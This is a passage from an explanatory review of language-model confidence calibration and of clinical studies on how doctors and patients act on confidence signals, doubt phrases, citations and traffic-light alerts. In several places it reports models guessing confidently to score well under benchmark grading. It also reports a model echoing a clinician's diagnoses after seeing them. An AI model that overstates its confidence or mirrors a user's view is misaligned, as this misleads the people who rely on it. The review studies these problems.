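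The argument about test scores is easier to check. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 25% chance of being right therefore earns a quarter of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing, so the best strategy is always to guess. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine graded this way. The tenth gave partial credit for "I don't know".

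"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question state a confidence target t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" would score zero. A model should then answer only when its probability of being right is above t, by the same arithmetic as the treatment threshold. At a target of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. If a model is 25% sure on each of 30 questions and guesses on all of them, it gains about 7.5 points under ordinary grading and loses about 195 under the proposed rule.

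Experiments support part of this account. Damani and colleagues' *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers, made models' calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues also argue that new scoring rules on public tests would change what companies train for, but they do not test this claim.

### Training for calibration and abstention

Damani and colleagues changed the reward. Their method, RLCR, has the model reason, answer and state a confidence c between 0 and 1. With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

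R = z − (c − z)²

The second term is the Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between the stated confidence and the outcome. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time on some kind of question. If it states 90%, the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. If it states 70%, the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, the lowest possible. Whatever the true probability is, stating it gives the lowest average penalty.

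*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reached the same formula by considering when a model should abstain. It assumes that each user wants an answer only if the model's confidence is above that user's threshold. If all thresholds between 0 and 1 are equally common, averaging the reward over users gives the formula. A model that learns to report its confidence honestly has therefore also learned when to abstain for each user, and whoever deploys it can choose the threshold afterwards.

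RLCR improved calibration both on the kinds of questions used in training and on others, with little or no loss of accuracy, and it did better than separate classifiers trained to assign a confidence after the fact. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) reports training two small models to answer questions about medical images, also with a Brier-style penalty. Calibration error fell by 60% or more on three tests, and accuracy did not fall. These results show that the training carries over from one set of questions to another. They are much weaker evidence that it would carry over to a doctor's open-ended question, where the right answer may be disputed.

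The method also has a built-in limit, identified in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Training of this kind usually samples a group of replies to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards, so the model can only learn from confidence values it already produces. If all eight replies in a group give 95% confidence, their rewards differ only by whether the answer was right, and training does not move the model towards 60%. Many models start with a similarly narrow range of high values. Recalibrating afterwards, as hospitals do with risk scores, could lower a constant 95% to the right average, but every answer would still have the same stated confidence.

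### How often current models guess

A language model abstains by writing that it doesn't know, whereas COMPOSER has a separate test for unfamiliar patients. The firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models abstain. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the firm's original test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. In October 2026 the firm released a version without the questions that had become too easy.

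The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of those it answered wrongly, partially or not at all. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort on the earlier version of the test (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

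Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic, has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.2 must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and left about 9% without a full answer. That implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57%, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly.

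A model with a lower rate can still give less reliable answers. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10. Its rate is 50%, because it answered 10 of the 20 questions it didn't get right. Another gets 40 right, gets 15 wrong and declines 45, for a rate of 25%. A user who receives an answer from the second model has a 27% chance of being misled, compared with 11% for the first. The third-lowest rate in the October version, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, so a low rate doesn't show that a model knows much. A model may also answer wrongly without guessing, because it has learned a false fact and has no internal sign of doubt.

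Test scores have begun to reward abstention. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on one test 10% of the weight in the firm's overall index and avoiding hallucination on it another 5%. Under these weights, if a model gets 60% of the questions right, answers 20% wrongly and declines 20%, guessing on one of the declined questions raises its index only if the guess is more than about 77% likely to be right. Other parts of the index, such as a 1,000-question set graded right or wrong, still reward any guess.

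### Why a language model is harder to check than a risk score

Hospitals rarely have a record of a language model's past answers and whether each was right. If a doctor notices a wrong answer and moves on, the error goes unrecorded. By the rule of thumb for risk scores, a validation would need at least 100 to 200 wrong answers. For a model that is right 90% of the time, a hospital would have to grade 1,000 to 2,000 answers, or 20 times as many to get a separate figure for each of 20 specialties.

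Users of a language model can also change the population of questions it receives just by asking about different things, much as Vanderbilt changed the patient population when it ran its suicide-risk model on a broader group. A clinic that uses a model mainly for skin complaints may find its stated confidence reliable, but much less so once staff start asking about vaccination policy.

A risk score also returns the same number whenever it gets the same data. A language model's stated confidence can change with the wording of the request, and most systems add some randomness to each reply. A hospital therefore has to validate the stated confidence for a specific model and prompt, and doctors who type their own questions will not be using that prompt.

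New versions cause the most abrupt changes in language models, whereas EuroSCORE's calibration worsened gradually over a decade. The hallucination rate fell from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate fell 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. As recently as November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

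These figures track guessing and don't directly measure the calibration of stated percentages. The best comparison of that calibration across versions comes from the two studies that gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same questions. GPT-5's ECE was about half of GPT-4o's in one study and a third in the other. But GPT-5 was half as likely as GPT-4o to choose "insufficient information" when the right answer was missing. The upgrade would therefore have helped a hospital that relied on the model's percentages but hurt one that relied on the model to abstain.

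## Studies of people acting on a language model's confidence

Better calibration helps users only if they see the model's confidence and it changes what they do. Chat services usually give an answer without a probability, so people judge its reliability from the wording, the length and the sources. Researchers have tested how accurate these judgments are and what happens when an answer comes with a signal of doubt.

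### What readers infer from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 American adults to estimate the probability that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o were right. Participants saw each question with the model's answer and explanation, but not the model's token probabilities, which the researchers used for comparison.

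Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates were not much better than guessing, with AUROCs of about 0.59 to 0.60. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may explain some of this overestimate. The researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, and the models got only about half of them right, so simply expecting a normal success rate would have made readers seem overconfident. But this doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

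In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. Readers were more confident when the phrase expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, but the longest explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for the longest explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement of about nine words.

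Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its confidence by keeping only the judgments in which the phrase happened to fit the token probability, such as "I am not sure" paired with a low probability. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. However, no participant had used a model whose wording was consistently reliable, so people might learn to do even better with one.

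Readers' own answers did not improve, even with the matched wording. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Readers had only their own knowledge to use, so recognising a doubtful answer did not help them find a better one.

### Phrases of doubt in medical answers

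*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 American online workers answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which were right for four questions and wrong for the other four. One of these groups saw the answers without any expression of doubt. In the other two, a random half of the answers began with a phrase of doubt, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but..."). The fourth group saw no AI answers.

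People who saw plain answers got 64% of the questions right, while people who saw answers that expressed doubt in the first person got 73% right. Those who saw doubt expressed impersonally got 68% right, but their difference from the plain-answer group could be due to chance. The group without AI did best, at 74%, but this is weak evidence about AI search in general because the AI's answers were wrong half the time. The table shows participants' accuracy separately for questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong.

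| What participants saw | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Plain answer, in the group that never saw doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Plain answer, in the first-person group | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person doubt | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Plain answer, in the impersonal group | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal doubt | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Doubt in the AI's answers helped people reject wrong ones, but they still did worse on those questions than people with no AI. In the first-person group, even wrong answers stated without doubt misled fewer people, so occasional doubt may have made participants more careful in general. They also reported searching the internet more often after a doubtful answer than after one without doubt (34% versus 23%).

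These results give a rough estimate of when a phrase of doubt is worth adding. Within the first-person group, it lowered accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the system was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the system was wrong. If p is the probability that an answer is right, the phrase helps when

8.4(1 − p) > 3.0p

which means p < 0.74. Doubt would therefore help on answers with less than about a 74% chance of being right and do harm on the rest. If a model is right 90% of the time and expresses doubt at random, its users will become slightly less accurate. The estimate rests on only four questions of each kind, in an analysis that Kim and colleagues call exploratory, so the true threshold could be quite different.

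The search answers date from 2023, and current models are much more accurate. People's reactions to a phrase like "I'm not sure" have probably changed less, but people may now expect AI answers to be right more often.

### General warnings and citations

Many services attach the same warning to every answer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested more structured information about AI's risks with 500 people looking for health information. This information reduced their trust in language models, especially when the risks concerned health, but did not make them more confident in deciding when to rely on one. People who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust, also without gaining this confidence. One would expect this from a warning that applies equally to right and wrong answers.

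Doctors may treat a citation as a sign that an answer is reliable, even though it is not a statement of confidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions unaided and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted correct advice that differed from their own answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. They resisted wrong advice 92% of the time without a citation and 35% with one.

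The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and those already persuaded by the advice may have read the source more generously, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of adding a citation. It does suggest that a phrase of doubt may have less effect when other parts of the answer make it look reliable.

### A traffic light beside ChatGPT's advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, Qazi and colleagues tested a signal that varied from case to case. They randomised 72 physicians, all trained in using language models, to diagnose six written cases with or without the signal. Both groups could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the 2025 trial, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the advice for three cases.

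The control group saw the advice alone. When physicians in the treatment group opened the advice, they first saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, below it, a confidence rating for that case, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating was the mean of three models' confidence in the recommendation (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1).

The light was red if the mean was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was at or above that accuracy but below 100%, and green at 100%. If the benchmark accuracy is 80%, ratings of 90%, 70% and 65% give red because their mean is 75%. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 95% give orange because a single rating below 100% brings the mean below 100%.

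Qazi and colleagues report that the treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9). Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. According to the registration on Syfrah, the most accurate final diagnosis earned 18 points, while each plausible diagnosis on the physician's list of three earned one, so the score depended heavily on the final choice. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 percentage points on those cases. The benefit is substantial, though the interval also allows for a small one.

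The trial can't show which cue produced the benefit, because every doctor in the treatment group saw both. The benchmark accuracy may have made them more sceptical of all the advice, or the light may have directed their attention to the bad advice. General scepticism is unusually useful when half the advice is wrong, but in ordinary use, where most advice is right, it could lead doctors to reject good recommendations more often than bad ones. A trial with four groups (neither cue, the benchmark alone, the light alone, and both) would separate the effects.

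### When the light is green and the advice is wrong

A green light could make a wrong recommendation more dangerous by leading a doctor not to check it. The strict rule for green should make this uncommon, but the rule can't prevent it when all three models give the same wrong advice with full confidence.

Errors were probably easier to flag in the trial than they would be in practice. Researchers had planted them, so even GPT-5.1 was rating advice that it might not have given itself. A model is more likely to rate its own mistakes highly, and whatever misled it may also mislead the other two models. The registered plan was to compare the signal's effect across colours, but the trial had three cases with errors, too few to learn much about wrong advice with a green light.

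Suppose, as a made-up example, that doctors catch 40 of 100 wrong recommendations without the light. With it, they catch 60% of the errors that get a warning colour and 10% of those that get green. If 80 errors get a warning, doctors catch 50 in total, 48 of those with a warning and two of the other 20. If only 50 get a warning, they catch 30 of those and five of the rest, and the total of 35 is lower than without the light. At these rates, the light helps only if it warns about more than 60 of the 100 errors.

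The fall in detection under a green light is an assumption, but one earlier result makes it plausible. When a mammography tool failed to mark a cancer, readers detected it less often than when they worked without the tool.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a traffic-light system that uses GPT-4o to check the work of clinical officers. It has been running since 2025 in Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi, which rely mainly on these officers. They have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. OpenAI funded the study, and several of the researchers worked there or at Penda.

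The tool runs when a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions. A green tick means it found no concern. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red marks a safety-critical problem and opens a window the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Each response includes a reason and a suggested action, but the clinician makes the decision. An earlier version gave advice only when asked, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits.

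The colours show how urgently the clinician should look at a problem, not how confident GPT-4o is that the problem exists. Penda used red for a high probability or a high severity of harm, so an unlikely but fatal error could be red even though a confidence rating for it would be low. The prompt also gave examples of each colour, such as red for missing vital signs. Penda relaxed the rules for incomplete histories after testing produced too many red alerts.

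The study randomly assigned about half of the clinicians in 15 clinics to use AI Consult and covered nearly 40,000 visits. For the other clinicians, the tool ran silently. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know about the tool, reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main period, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. For diagnosis, this meant one fewer error in about every 18 visits.

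These reductions may partly reflect better notes rather than better care. The reviewers judged care from the written record, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to complete that record. If a clinician had always asked about allergies but started writing down the answer only after an alert, the reviewers would see an improvement even though the care had not changed. Two reviewers of the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa values of 0.22 to 0.29).

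### How responses changed over time

Penda's managers tracked the share of visits in which the tool's last response on at least one part of the record was red. At first this was 35% to 40% both for clinicians who saw the alerts and for those who didn't, so seeing them had made little difference. Penda then coached clinicians, chose a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and told clinicians how their rates compared with their peers'. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

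Diagnostic and treatment errors also fell more after this coaching began. In the first month the reductions were 6% and 4%, and either could have been due to chance. Penda had made the tool faster during that month, so coaching may not be the only reason for the improvement. Clinicians who know that managers count red alerts could also edit a note until the colour changes without changing the patient's care.

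The share of visits that began with a red alert also fell from 45% to 35% in the group with AI Consult, but stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. This suggests that clinicians learned what the tool would flag and dealt with it beforehand, since alerts that only annoyed them would not be expected to have this effect.

The reviewers' judgments also show how well a colour indicates the quality of care. The table gives the share of visits with an error, by the tool's final colour for that part of the visit.

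| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests ordered | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colours were informative about history, diagnosis and treatment, but not about tests. Reviewers still found errors in about one in five diagnoses and one in three treatment plans marked with a green tick, so a clinician who took green to mean that the plan was correct would often have been wrong by the reviewers' standards.

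### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI Consult improved patients' health. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

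The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, as they nearly did in the SCREEN sepsis trial. The two groups were unevenly spread across clinics; at one, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. Adjusting for this is reasonable, but it makes the result depend more on the statistical model. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the data were compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more.

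Clinicians' notes improved with AI Consult. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan when the clinician had the tool, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. But clinicians prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients about as often with the tool as without it. Few primary care patients have a treatment failure within two weeks whatever the clinician does, so even a real improvement in decisions might prevent few failures.

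The trial also started four days after the earlier study ended, in nearly the same clinics. If some clinicians in the control group had already learned from the tool, the comparison would understate its effect.

An expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20%, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel judged 72% of their decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified. Since clinicians ignored the advice entirely in only 23% of alerts, many of the unjustified decisions must have involved following at least part of it.

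This is a much better response than most drug alerts get, but clinicians still did not use a good deal of sound advice. The trial added no incentives to use the tool. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a baby's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Such cases are important but too rare for a trial of this size to measure.

### Words, numbers, colours and abstention

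None of these studies showed people the same confidence in several formats, so a comparison has to draw on different tasks and different users.

Small differences in how a language model words its confidence can greatly change how often people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% with "I'm quite sure it's". A model could switch between the last three phrases without any change in its accuracy. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a survey in which some readers took a probability word to mean a chance near zero and others took the same word to mean a chance near 50%.

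Numbers avoid this ambiguity. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which people performed better when shown an AI system's numerical confidence, but also research in which even experts misread numerical uncertainty. In Qazi's trial, participants saw the number alongside a light and a benchmark, so the effect of the number alone is unknown. A precise number can also be wrong, and in the breast cancer experiment false risk estimates misled junior residents.

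Colours are quicker to read than numbers, but someone other than the clinician has chosen the cut-offs. At Penda, a red alert came with a suggested action and the clinician had to acknowledge it, so the display was closer to directive than assistive. The Penda results are evidence for that whole arrangement, including the coaching, and don't show that a coloured confidence rating would work by itself.

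Software can also show where a clinician and a model disagree. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 clinicians and a customised GPT-4. The clinician and the model each assessed a case, and the software then listed where they agreed and disagreed, with comments. Clinicians scored 85% when the model went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. Among clinicians who went first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

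A model's agreement with a clinician is weaker evidence if the model has already seen the clinician's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list of diagnoses, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician went first and in 3% when the model went first. A clinician who took the agreement as confirmation may partly have been seeing their own opinion repeated.

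Abstention has the least direct evidence, because none of these experiments used a language model that declined to answer. The group without AI in the study by Kim and colleagues gives a rough idea of what might happen. When the system would have been wrong, people with no answer did 12.7 points better than people who saw first-person doubt (64.7% and 52.0%). When it would have been right, they did 11.3 points worse (77.9% and 89.2%). Abstaining therefore beats expressing doubt when

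12.7(1 − p) > 11.3p

or p < 0.53. Together with the earlier threshold, this suggests a plain answer above about 74%, a doubtful one between 53% and 74%, and no answer below that. These cut-offs apply only to people who can easily search for themselves, as nearly all of the group without AI did. A patient with no other source would lose more when a model abstained, while a wrong answer about a dangerous drug would justify abstaining at a much higher probability.

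Frequent expressions of doubt may also drive users away. People who saw the system express doubt in the first person rated their willingness to use it again at 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 among those who saw only plain answers. If abstention has the same effect, some users may switch to a model that answers everything.
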